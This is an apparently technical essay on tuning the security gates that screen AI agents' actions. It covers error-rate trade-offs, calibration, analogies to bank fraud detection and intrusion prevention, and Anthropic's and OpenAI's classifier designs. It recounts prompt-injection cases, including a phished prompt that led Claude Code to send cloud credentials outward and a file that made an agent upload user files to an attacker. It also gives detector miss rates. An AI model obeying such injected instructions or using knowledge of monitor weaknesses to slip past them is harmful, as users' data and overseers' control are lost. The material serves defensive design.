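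The operator should judge a stricter setting by the flags it adds rather than by its average flag. On the infrastructure agent, the average flag at the strict setting has a 0.03% chance of being correct, which is above the 0.01% threshold. But going from medium to strict adds 26,000 wrong blocks and catches only 0.7 more attacks. The added flags have a 0.003% chance of being correct, which is below the threshold, and they cost $780,000 to prevent $210,000 of damage.

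The same costs give an upper limit for the false-positive tolerance. At a 10% miss rate, the infrastructure agent's gate stops 9 attacks per million actions and saves $2.7 million. That equals the cost of 90,000 wrong blocks, so the break-even false-positive rate is 9%. The break-even rate is also 9% for the office assistant, but 0.018% for the support agent and 0.0054% for rollbacks. Above these rates, the gate costs more than it saves. A sensible tolerance is usually much lower, since the strict setting, at 3%, is well within the 9% limit and still costs more than twice as much as the medium setting.

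### Capping one error rate instead

Sometimes nobody can put a credible figure on the harm from a missed attack, for example when an agent has access to patients' records or to a system whose failure could kill someone. The alternative is to set a maximum for one error rate and minimize the other within that limit, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses the example of cancer diagnosis. Telling a cancer patient that they are healthy is much worse than alarming a healthy person, so a doctor can cap the rate of missed cancers without putting a monetary value on a life.

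To cap the false-positive rate at 0.4%, an operator could run the gate on 10,000 recorded legitimate actions, sort them by score, and set the cut-off so that the gate flags only the top 40. The operator then accepts whatever miss rate results. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that a cut-off that exactly meets the cap on the sample may exceed it in use. The operator therefore needs some margin and has to test to find out how much.

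This approach needs no cost estimates. It also needs no base rate, because the false-positive rate is measured only on legitimate actions and the false-negative rate only on harmful ones. That is an advantage when attackers can change the base rate quickly.

Capping the false-positive rate can leave the false-negative rate very high. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that screen the text returned by an agent's tools for prompt injections. With each detector's false-positive rate set to 1%, they caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of injections on a benchmark that resembled its training data and 2.1% on AgentDojo. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses this with a third answer, "undecided", so that both error rates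 can stay low among the cases the classifier does decide. A gate could refer the undecided cases to a person.

A cap also sets an implicit limit on how many wrong blocks the operator will accept to stop one more attack. In the first section's example, a 5% tolerance ruled out the 2% threshold for the office assistant. That threshold would have stopped 3 more attacks and added 98 wrong blocks. At the office assistant's costs, the operator would have spent $490 to prevent $15,000 of damage. Rejecting the change treats a missed attack as no worse than about 33 wrong blocks, although the operator's own estimate is 1,000.

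An operator who can estimate the cost ratio to within about a factor of ten should therefore use the costs to set the threshold. A cap on an error rate makes more sense if the ratio can't be estimated, or if a contract or regulation fixes the rate. The natural error to cap is the one that does more harm, which is wrong blocks for the support agent and misses for the infrastructure agent's ordinary work.

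### How wrong blocks accumulate over a task

The 64% chance of a wrong block in the first section's 20-action task comes from a general formula. If the gate makes independent errors at rate f, the chance of at least one wrong block in n legitimate actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 200 checks at 0.4%, this is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ = 55%. The average number of wrong blocks is 0.8 per task.

The effect is larger for gates that check many small pieces of text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into windows and flags the document if any window looks like an injection. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a 1% false-positive rate per window would become 98% per document. By the same formula, keeping the chance of a wrong block in a 200-action task to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.026% per action, roughly a fifteenth of 0.4%.

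Errors are rarely independent, and Liu's results show how much this matters. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for two agent benchmarks with no attacks present, so every flag was a false positive. The tasks averaged 3.5 tool outputs on AgentDojo and 2.3 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The last column is approximate because it applies the formula to those averages.

| Detector and benchmark | Outputs wrongly flagged | Tasks with at least one wrong flag | Formula's prediction |
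|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12.4% | 12% |
| ProtectAI v1, τ-bench | 5.1% | 6.8% | 11% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |

The formula's estimate is about right in the first row and too high in the others, presumably because a detector that flags one output in a task tends to flag similar ones. It is a reasonable pessimistic estimate for planning. These tasks are short, though, and this clustering could matter much more over 200 actions.

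An operator can avoid the independence assumption by setting the cut-off on whole tasks. *E-valuator* (2025) does this by recording the highest score in each of a set of successful runs. To flag at most 5% of legitimate tasks, the operator sets the cut-off at the level that only 5% of those highest scores exceed, with some allowance for sampling error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likewise defines a false alarm as any alarm during a safe sequence, however many steps the sequence has.

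The accumulation of wrong blocks over a task doesn't change the cost-based threshold as long as each one costs the same. At $30 each, 0.8 wrong blocks add $24 to the cost of a task, and the original calculation already included that cost alongside the benefit of preventing attacks. The threshold changes if one wrong block ends the whole task. For a 200-action task worth $1,000, a wrong block then costs $1,000 instead of $30, and the infrastructure agent's threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.33%.

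Blocks vary a lot in how often they end tasks, even within one gate. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a gate called Policy-Guard on 1,242 episodes with no attack, and it blocked at least one call in 24.7% of them. Of the 374 blocked calls, 52 were correctly blocked because the task didn't authorise them. Another 175 were authorised and went through later, once the agent had completed a step such as getting the user's confirmation. The remaining 147 were authorised but never went through. They occurred in 101 episodes (8.1%), all but one of which failed. Counting every episode with a block as a lost task would have overstated the damage threefold.

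### When the score isn't a probability

A score between 0 and 1 often isn't a probability. Liu found that PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a tool's message confirming that a password had been updated. If that score were a probability, it would justify blocking the message at any threshold.

A score is calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the actions scored 2% are harmful. One common cause of poor calibration is training data with too many attacks, and Elkan shows how to correct for it. Suppose a classifier trained on data that was half attacks gives an action a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If the real base rate is 1 in 100,000, the odds shrink by a factor of 100,000, to 19 in 100,000. The corrected probability is 0.019%, which is just high enough to block an action in the infrastructure agent's ordinary work but far too low to block one in any other row of the table.

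The correction assumes that only the proportion of attacks has changed and that attacks and legitimate work look the same as in training. Attackers or ordinary changes to the agent can make this assumption false. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools their detectors had seen in training, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% and another's from 4.5% to 74%, with the cut-offs unchanged. An operator who gives an agent new tools should therefore measure the error rates again.

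Applying the cost rule to uncalibrated scores can be worse than ignoring the costs. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that decide whether to offer unrequested help, where the two possible errors also have different costs. Using a model's raw probabilities, a threshold derived from the costs caught 38.5% of the moments when help was welcome, while a plain 50% threshold caught 92.4%. The cost-based threshold also led to a larger share of unwanted offers (40% against 28%). The same thing could easily happen with a security gate, though the study didn't test one.

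Very low thresholds make calibration harder. To use a 0.01% threshold directly, the infrastructure agent's gate would have to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm from a 1 in 100,000 chance. If a language model outputs "1%" for every routine action, the gate would block all of them. It is usually more practical to treat the score as a ranking, measure error rates at several cut-offs, and compare total costs as in the table of settings above.

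### Telling the model about the costs

If the gate is a language model, the operator could put the costs in its prompt and let it decide. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this on code review, where a model approves or rejects a proposed change to a program (a patch). For each of 360 reported issues, they used one patch that had passed an automated test and one that had failed, 720 patches in total. Four models estimated each patch's probability of failing and decided whether to accept it.

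In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one cost the same. In the other, accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much, and the prompt included the resulting threshold of 9.1%. The patch and all the other evidence were the same, so the estimated probability of failure should not have changed, but it moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

Some of this was noise, because the models' answers also varied when the prompt didn't change. The movement exceeded that noise by about 4 to 7 points for three of the four models, and the result for DeepSeek was unclear. On average, three of the models reported *lower* risk when told that bad patches were expensive, which is the dangerous direction. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave the threshold itself as its estimate 37 times.

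The next table shows the loss per issue under the 10:1 costs. Rejecting both patches always gives a loss of 1 because it wrongly rejects the good one.

| Model | Average change in reported probability | Loss from the model's own decisions | Loss when code applied the threshold to the equal-cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 points | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
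| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 15.3 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

All four models did worse than rejecting everything. For three of them, the main problem was that their probability estimates had become worse. Those three mostly followed the decision rule, with decisions that matched their stated probabilities in 88% to 98% of cases. Applying the 9.1% threshold in ordinary code to the estimates from the equal-cost prompt reduced the loss for every model.

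Kudum and colleagues also built a pipeline that kept the steps fully separate. The reviewer estimated the risk without seeing any costs, a second model added its own score, and code combined the two and applied the threshold. With equal costs, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches and had a loss of 0.69 to 0.85. At 10:1, it accepted nothing because the scores weren't accurate enough to put any patch's risk of failure below 9.1%.

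That last result depends on the test set, in which half the patches were bad. Under Elkan's correction, a patch with a 20% chance of failing in this test would have a 2.7% chance if only 1 patch in 10 were bad, and the pipeline could then accept it. Agents' actions start from a far lower base rate, so a gate can allow most of them by default. But if the cost ratio is very high, the rule can still block everything. If 1 in 1,000 of the infrastructure agent's actions were harmful, even an action that the example gate didn't flag would have about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, which is high enough for the rule to block it. The operator would then need a gate with fewer misses or a way to reduce the damage from each miss.

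Operators should ask the model only for the risk and keep the costs in code. The experiment covers four models and one kind of task, so operators should run the same check on their own gate by changing only the costs in the prompt and checking whether the probabilities change more than they do between repeated runs.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

Calibration can't fix a score that barely distinguishes harmful actions from legitimate ones. Several recent gates measure how strongly outside text influenced an action, on the theory that an agent under attack is following someone else's text rather than its user's request. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) tested this idea with 24 matched cases. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the user gives Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with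 a banking tool. The transfer is identical and equally authorised in both.

Looking the number up made the transfer seem more like an attack in all 24 cases, whichever of two models computed the score. In a third version, the money went to Mallory, whom the user hadn't chosen. These unauthorised transfers looked more suspicious on average than the authorised ones, but the harmless switch in where the number came from changed the score more than the switch of recipient did.

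No threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. At settings that flagged no authorised actions, the gate missed 36 of 48 unauthorised actions (75%) with one scoring model and 30 of 48 (62.5%) with the other. Zero false positives in 24 independent cases is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 12%.

At a more aggressive setting, the first model flagged 36 of the 48 unauthorised actions, but also 30 of the 48 authorised ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.2, compared with 225 for the gate in the earlier example. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a flagged action would have about a 0.0012% chance of being harmful, which is too low to justify a block even on the infrastructure agent. Ahad and colleagues built these cases to be hard for this kind of score, so the figures don't measure how often it fails in everyday use. But any agent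 that looks things up for its user will produce some actions like the ones in these cases.

AgentWatcher, a different kind of gate that reasons about what the influential text means, did better when the outside text agreed with the user. It flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, authorised or not. An attacker's text will often contradict the user, and the gate would then stop the user's own request along with the attack.

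Ahad and colleagues also ran a third gate, AttriGuard, on live tasks with contradictory text. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the gate and in 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent still completed the user's request in 12 of 13 cases. In all nine cases where it blocked an authorised action, the user did not get the result they requested.

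## How fraud detection and intrusion prevention vary their thresholds

Banks and network administrators both weigh wrong blocks against missed attacks, and neither uses one threshold for everything. Banks need less suspicion to stop a large payment than a small one. Intrusion prevention systems, which block suspicious network traffic, can be stricter for an important server than for a desktop computer. Agent operators can copy much of this approach, but they rarely know how much an action puts at risk, and they may never find out that an attack succeeded.

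### Why large payments get a lower threshold

A bank that lets a fraudulent payment through loses roughly the amount of the payment. Checking with the cardholder costs about the same whatever the amount. So as payments get larger, a missed fraud becomes more expensive relative to a wrong block, and the cost rule gives a lower threshold.

Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013), in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, assume that each flagged payment costs €2.50, because someone has to contact the cardholder whether or not the payment is fraudulent. Allowing a payment costs its amount times the probability of fraud, p. The bank should therefore flag a payment when

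p ≥ €2.50 / amount

This gives a threshold of 12.5% for a €20 payment and 0.125% for a €2,000 payment.

Under other cost assumptions, the fraud probability needed to refuse a payment still falls as the amount rises, but its level differs. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance plus the bank's lost 2% fee, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from a company that supports the scikit-learn software library, uses €10 plus the lost 2% fee for a wrong refusal and adds €20 to the cost of each missed fraud.

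| Cost of wrongly stopping a payment | Threshold at 20 | Threshold at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €2.50 (Correa Bahnsen and colleagues) | 12.5% | 0.125% |
| €10 plus the lost fee (Probabl) | 20.6% | 2.4% |
| $20 plus the lost fee (Elkan) | 33.8% | 2.9% |

At 2,000, the highest threshold is 23 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the fee, which grows with the payment and keeps the last two thresholds above about 2% however large the payment is. The infrastructure agent's rollback is a similar case. An action with more at stake in both directions doesn't necessarily need a much lower threshold.

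Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tested their rule on data from a large European card processor. They trained several models on payments from January to October 2012 and tested them on 125,000 payments from November and December, 600 of them fraudulent. The table shows the results for their best model. The cost is the money lost to missed fraud plus €2.50 for each flag.

| How the bank decides | Total cost |
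|---|---|
| Allow every payment | €148,562 |
| Flag at 50% | €47,669 |
| Flag at one threshold tuned on earlier data | €45,504 |
| Threshold depends on the amount, raw scores | €58,165 |
| Threshold depends on the amount, corrected scores | €36,634 |

The raw scores were too high because half the payments in the training sample were fraudulent, and varying the threshold with those scores made the results worse. After the scores were corrected for the true fraud rate, the varying threshold cost €8,870 less than the single tuned threshold, even though it caught almost 25% fewer fraudulent payments. It missed more small frauds but caught the expensive ones, so a bank that compared the two systems by their miss rates would have chosen the one that cost more. The varying threshold was also the cheapest method when a flag cost €1 or €5.

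Probabl found a much smaller benefit. On a test set with 246 frauds, a single tuned threshold earned €238,123, and an amount-dependent threshold with recalibrated scores earned €238,588. Perfect decisions would have earned €251,032, so varying the threshold closed only about 4% of the remaining gap, and one large fraud could account for the entire €465 difference. The benefit may have been small partly because most payments scored close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changed few decisions. Varying it should help most when many cases are uncertain.

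### What a wrongly declined payment costs

All three figures for a wrong block in the first table are assumptions, and good measurements are hard to find. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* lists customer inconvenience, pointless investigations and damage to the company's reputation as costs that are difficult to estimate in practice. *False Positives in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that combining several models cut the total cost of fraud by almost 30%. That figure is useful to a bank choosing a model, but it doesn't measure the cost of one wrong decline.

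When a bank wrongly declines payments, it probably loses more from customers who stop using the card than from the payments themselves. Many customers try again or use another card, and the bank loses only its fee on those who don't, so the value of the declined payments would be a poor estimate of its loss. Suppose that 1 in 100 wrongly declined customers leaves, and that each would have brought in €500 of profit. This adds an average of €5 per wrong decline to the €2.50 for contacting the cardholder. The threshold rises from 12.5% to 30% for a €20 payment and from 0.125% to 0.37% for a €2,000 payment.

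A bank could replace the 1 in 100 with a measurement. It learns which declines were wrong when cardholders confirm that they attempted the payment, and it could compare those cardholders' spending over the next few months with that of similar customers whose payments went through. An agent operator could similarly check how many users give the agent less work or switch the gate off after a wrong block.

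### The EU's exemption for low-risk payments

EU law uses the size of a payment differently. For most online payments, the payer has to pass strong customer authentication, which means proving their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Regulation 2018/389, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), lets a payment provider skip this step for a payment that meets three conditions:

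- The provider's overall fraud rate is no higher than a reference rate.
- The amount is within the limit that goes with that rate.
- A real-time check finds no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a payer in an abnormal location.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the reference rates:

| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
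|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. It includes authenticated payments, and fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. Some firms wanted to calculate a separate rate for each size of payment, but the European Banking Authority (EBA) rejected this in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10% can therefore exempt card payments only up to €100, even if it has hardly any fraud on larger ones.

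For cards, the limit rises fivefold from the first row to the last, while the permitted fraud rate falls by a factor of 13. If exempt payments were fraudulent at the permitted rate, the expected loss on a payment at the limit would be 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. The expected loss is therefore roughly level across the first two limits, but at €500 the rule is stricter than the larger amount alone would justify.

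The reference rate caps the provider's fraud rate over a quarter, but the provider still chooses its own threshold for each payment. If its fraud rate goes above the reference rate, it has to report this to the regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the reference rate, it loses the exemption for payments of that size and can use it again only after a quarter at or below the rate. Auditors check the figures at least once a year.

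An operator could do the same for an agent by letting it act without approval up to a certain level of possible damage, as long as its record stays good. The operator would also need to limit wrong blocks. These exemption rules set no such limit, so a provider can keep its fraud rate low by declining many legitimate payments.

Any rule that treats small amounts leniently also encourages attackers to split a large one. At Correa Bahnsen's thresholds, a thief who makes 100 payments of €20 faces a 12.5% threshold each time, instead of the 0.125% threshold for a single payment of €2,000. A separate EU exemption for payments of up to €30 limits this by applying only while the payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A gate that is lenient about small deletions needs a running total too, or an agent could empty a database a few rows at a time.

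### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

The EU is replacing these rules with the Payment Services Regulation, which isn't law yet. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

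The agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps a risk-based exemption but leaves the details to the EBA, which has a year from entry into force to draft new standards. These must cover when a payment counts as low-risk and how providers calculate their fraud rates, so the percentages in the table could change. The EBA must also balance fraud risk against the customer's experience, particularly for small payments, which gives it a reason to consider the burden of unnecessary checks.

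Another change will affect the threshold more directly by making a bank refund customers in full when a fraudster poses as the bank and talks them into a payment. The bank can refuse only if it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Customers now bear many of these losses because they authorised the payments, so a bank that counts only its own losses has little reason to stop them. It will have a strong reason once it must give refunds. Similarly, an operator whose agent can harm other people will set the threshold too high if it leaves their losses out of the cost of a missed attack.

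### Cisco's risk rating

Intrusion prevention systems compare network traffic with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. A match can trigger an alert or a block. Cisco's *How Risk Rating is Calculated in IOS IPS* describes how one of the company's older systems chose between them. It gave each match a rating from 0 to 100, based on three numbers:

- **Severity** is the damage the traffic could do: 25, 50, 75 or 100.
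- **Signature reliability**, from 0 to 100, is how accurately the signature identifies an attack. Cisco calls this fidelity. It is lower if legitimate programs produce similar traffic, or if the attack works only on certain software.
- **Target value** is the importance of the machine: 75 for low, 100 for medium (the default), 150 for high and 200 for mission-critical. The customer sets this one.

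The rating is severity × reliability × target value / 10,000, with a maximum of 100. Cisco gives the example of a customer who drops traffic rated 90 or more and ignores alerts rated 50 or less. Here is what those settings do with a signature of severity 100 and an assumed reliability of 60:

| Target | Calculation | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 100 × 60 × 75 / 10,000 | 45 | Ignore |
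| Medium value | 100 × 60 × 100 / 10,000 | 60 | Alert |
| High value | 100 × 60 × 150 / 10,000 | 90 | Block |
| Mission-critical | 100 × 60 × 200 / 10,000 | 120, capped at 100 | Block |

A low-value machine can't get a rating above 75, so with these settings the system never blocks traffic to it. On a mission-critical server, the system blocks traffic that matches a signature of the highest severity if the signature's reliability is at least 45.

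Al (2007), a user of Cisco's support forum, worried that a signature with high severity and low reliability might block an ordinary text post because it contained "select" followed by "from", as many database attacks do. According to the reply, the system blocked only at ratings of 90 to 100 by default, so a signature of the highest severity needed a reliability of at least 90 at the default target value. But if the customer marked the web server as mission-critical, one with a reliability of 45 could block the post.

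The rating resembles an expected loss, with reliability in place of the probability of an attack, and severity and target value in place of the damage. It leaves out the cost of a wrong block. An important server is usually also one where interruptions are expensive, and if both costs double, the cost rule leaves the threshold where it was. Cisco's formula makes the system stricter anyway. (An attacker who knows this could also imitate an attack to get legitimate traffic blocked.)

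The scale also gives the most important machine only 2.7 times the weight of the least important, though the real difference in damage could easily be a factor of 1,000. Because the rating isn't a probability, an operator could use a similar rating to rank an agent's actions but not to apply the cost rule directly.

### The Core Rule Set and detection-only mode

The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of rules for web application firewalls, which check requests before they reach a website. It has two separate settings for strictness.

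The paranoia level, from 1 to 4, determines which rules run. Level 1 is the default, and its rules rarely match ordinary requests. Each higher level adds stricter rules that catch better-disguised attacks but also match more legitimate requests. Level 4 is for very sensitive systems whose operators have time to deal with many false positives.

The anomaly threshold determines how much evidence the firewall needs before it blocks a request. Each rule that matches the request adds points: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. By default, the firewall blocks an incoming request at 5 points, so one critical match is enough, as is a warning plus a notice. At a threshold of 10, it would take two critical matches.

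The points aren't probabilities, and a request gets them twice for one piece of evidence if two rules match the same harmless phrase. This happens more often at higher paranoia levels, where more rules overlap, so an operator who raises the level without changing the threshold makes the firewall stricter both by adding rules and by counting more evidence twice.

When a rule keeps blocking legitimate requests, the operator can raise the threshold or write an exception, for example by switching off that rule for one form field. The exception is usually better because a higher threshold weakens every other rule. The equivalent for the infrastructure agent would be to relax only the gate rule that blocks its rollbacks.

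Operators usually find these problems by running new rules in detection-only mode first. The firewall logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. After a few weeks, the operator reads the log, writes exceptions for the legitimate requests and turns on blocking. Operators can also turn on blocking with a threshold so high that no request reaches it, such as 10,000, and lower it in steps. Version 4 of the Core Rule Set also has separate paranoia levels for blocking and detection. A site can block at level 1 while logging what level 2 would have flagged, so the operator sees the extra false positives before accepting them.

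Detection-only mode works for agents too, but the new rules give no protection during the trial. That hardly matters for the support agent. On the infrastructure agent, where a missed attack costs $300,000, the operator should leave the existing gate on while the new rules run in detection-only mode.

An agent's wrong blocks are also harder to count from the log. After a real block, the agent would have stopped or tried something else, but in detection-only mode it carries on, so five flags in one task might correspond to a single real block. The operator can instead count tasks with at least one flag, but can't tell from the log whether the agent would have recovered from the block. A trial also covers only what happens during it, so a month without an outage includes no emergency rollbacks, which are the infrastructure agent's most harmful actions to block by mistake.

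### What carries over to agents

The easiest idea to copy is a threshold that depends on the possible damage, including which system the action affects. In the table below, a wrong block costs the infrastructure agent's operator $30, as before. The damage figures are invented except the last, which is for the 17.5-hour outage in the earlier cost estimate.

| Action | Damage if harmful | Threshold |
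|---|---|---|
| Delete a test server | $500 | 5.7% |
| Delete a production server | $20,000 | 0.15% |
| Delete the production database | $2,100,000 | 0.0014% |

The highest threshold is about 4,000 times the lowest, although all three actions are deletions by the same agent.

A bank can read the amount of a payment from the payment order. That amount is a good first estimate of the loss, though the total may be higher because a thief may use the card again. The $2.1 million figure for the database is a guess, and some actions have no obvious maximum loss. If the office assistant forwards one e-mail to a stranger, it could do no harm, or it could expose every account whose password was in the attachment.

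Operators can sometimes cap the possible loss. If the company's cloud provider keeps deleted databases for 48 hours and engineers can restore one in an hour, the damage falls to $120,000 (one hour at $2,000 a minute). The threshold for deleting the database then rises from 0.0014% to 0.025%. A daily limit on payments or on messages to new recipients would have a similar effect, because the amount at stake would be closer to a known figure.

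The other big difference is that banks eventually learn about many of their mistakes. Cardholders read their statements and report payments they didn't make. The fraud labels in Correa Bahnsen's data came from these reports, after an investigation, and from the processor's own staff. An agent's user gets no monthly statement of its actions, and may not notice that a file was stolen because the original is still there. The gate could ask users whether they wanted an action, but users who approve nearly every prompt without reading it don't provide reliable labels.

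Confirmed attacks on agents are also rare. Correa Bahnsen's full data set had 20,000 frauds in 80 million payments, or 1 in 4,000. If the infrastructure agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, about four a year will be harmful. At that rate, the operator would need about 164 years to collect 600 cases, the number in Correa Bahnsen and colleagues' test set. An operator therefore can't tune an agent's threshold on past incidents, as a bank does, and has to rely on cost estimates and simulated attacks.

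This also weakens the case for giving an agent more freedom after a good record. If the gate missed an average of three attacks a quarter, at $300,000 each, the losses would average $900,000 a quarter, yet about one quarter in 20 would pass without a miss. A quarter with no known incidents is therefore only moderate evidence that the infrastructure agent can safely be given more freedom, and weaker evidence if some attacks go unnoticed.

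The agreed text of the new EU regulation requires payment providers to exchange information about suspected fraud, because one provider may see only part of a pattern. Agent operators each have even fewer cases, so they would probably gain more from a similar arrangement, if they can share details of an attack without exposing their users' data.

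## Choosing which actions to check and what a flag triggers

The gate in the earlier examples checks every action and blocks whatever it flags. An operator can improve on that by checking fewer actions and choosing a milder response than a block. It helps to decide in this order: which permissions to remove because the task doesn't need them, which harmless actions to exempt, how to check the rest, which few actions to forbid outright, and what happens after a flag. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their designs for coding agents, with error rates.

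### Removing permissions first

Every gate misses some attacks, but an agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a database agent, which a company can deploy far more widely with read-only access than with write access to production.

The same article describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher phished an Anthropic employee into running a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a gate that compares actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch. Blocking outside network access would have prevented the leak regardless of who gave the instruction.

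Permissions can also be broader than they look. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could reach only a short list of internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to run. An outside report showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's files to that address with an attacker's account key, so they went to the attacker's account. Anthropic now rejects any key except the session's own.

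An operator can go further and grant a permission only when the task reaches the step that needs it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version risk-aware causal gating. It hides a risky tool until the tool is needed for the next step towards the user's goal and a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation, has authorised its use. If a user asks the agent to answer Dana's e-mail about the budget, the system first shows the agent a search tool, then one for reading mail, then one for drafting. It shows the sending tool only after confirming the recipient. If the user asks only for a summary, the sending tool stays hidden, so an injected instruction to forward the message can't work.

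They tested risk-aware gating on 80 tasks they had written themselves, with three differently worded injections for each. They compared it with a filter that also shows only the next useful tool but ignores risk. With that filter, each of seven models made the injected call in 25% of attacks. With risk-aware gating, the models made it in 0% of attacks and still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool.

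The experiment mainly confirms that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The 25% comes entirely from 20 of the 80 tasks, where the plain filter exposed the risky tool too early by construction, so it doesn't measure how often models obey injections. The setup also forced most models to pick one of the visible tools, which may be why seven very different models got identical results.

The protection also depends on what counts as authorisation. When attackers could forge it, the attack success rate went back to 25%. In this benchmark, reading an e-mail is enough to authorise deleting it, which is a weak standard.

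Hiding tools can block legitimate work too. When Iyer and Babu set the penalty for risky routes too low, the system planned to use a risky shortcut, then withheld the required tool for lack of authorisation. Half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed. An operator who removes permissions automatically should count such failures as incorrect blocks.

### Exempting harmless actions

Most of an agent's actions can do little damage, and letting them skip the gate avoids wrongly blocking them. Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of the 10,000 Codex actions in the OpenAI snapshot ran inside the sandbox without review. If the same share of a 200-action task skipped the gate, about 14 actions would be left to check. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one wrong block would fall from 55% to about 5%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the gate would rarely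 have flagged the harmless actions anyway, and the remaining 14 are the most likely to look suspicious.

Attacks can get through a badly written exemption. Anthropic suspends very broad rules, such as the ones for Python described earlier, while its gate is on. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic warns that a rule may allow a command with a destructive option that its author didn't anticipate. Operators can instead send every shell command (a text command to the operating system) to the gate, which makes the agent slower.

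If too many routine actions reach the gate, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient. For example, an operator can let the agent write to one more folder or exempt a precise command that runs a project's tests.

Exempting reads from checks is safe for the office assistant and the infrastructure agent only if the gate checks what the agent does afterwards, because a message or a log can contain an attacker's instructions.

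### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's gate for Claude Code, auto mode, sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, plus whatever the user's own narrow rules permit.
- **Tier 2** allows edits to files in the project folder, since the user can review and undo them later.
- **Tier 3** sends everything else to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

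The classifier is a language model that checks an action in up to two stages. The first stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If it flags the action, the second stage looks at the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

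Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Legitimate actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks, but it also clears some harmful actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% comes from only 52 cases and is compatible with a true miss rate between about 9% and 30%. (6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs.)

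The value of the second stage depends on the actions that the first stage flags and the second clears. This group includes 8.1% of legitimate actions and 10.4% of overeager ones. If other harmful actions behave like the overeager ones, an action in this group has about 1.3 times the average odds of being harmful. For the infrastructure agent, with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that is a 0.0013% chance. This is below its 0.01% threshold for ordinary work, so the gate should let these actions through. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 0.013%, which is above the threshold, and the operator should block on the first stage alone.

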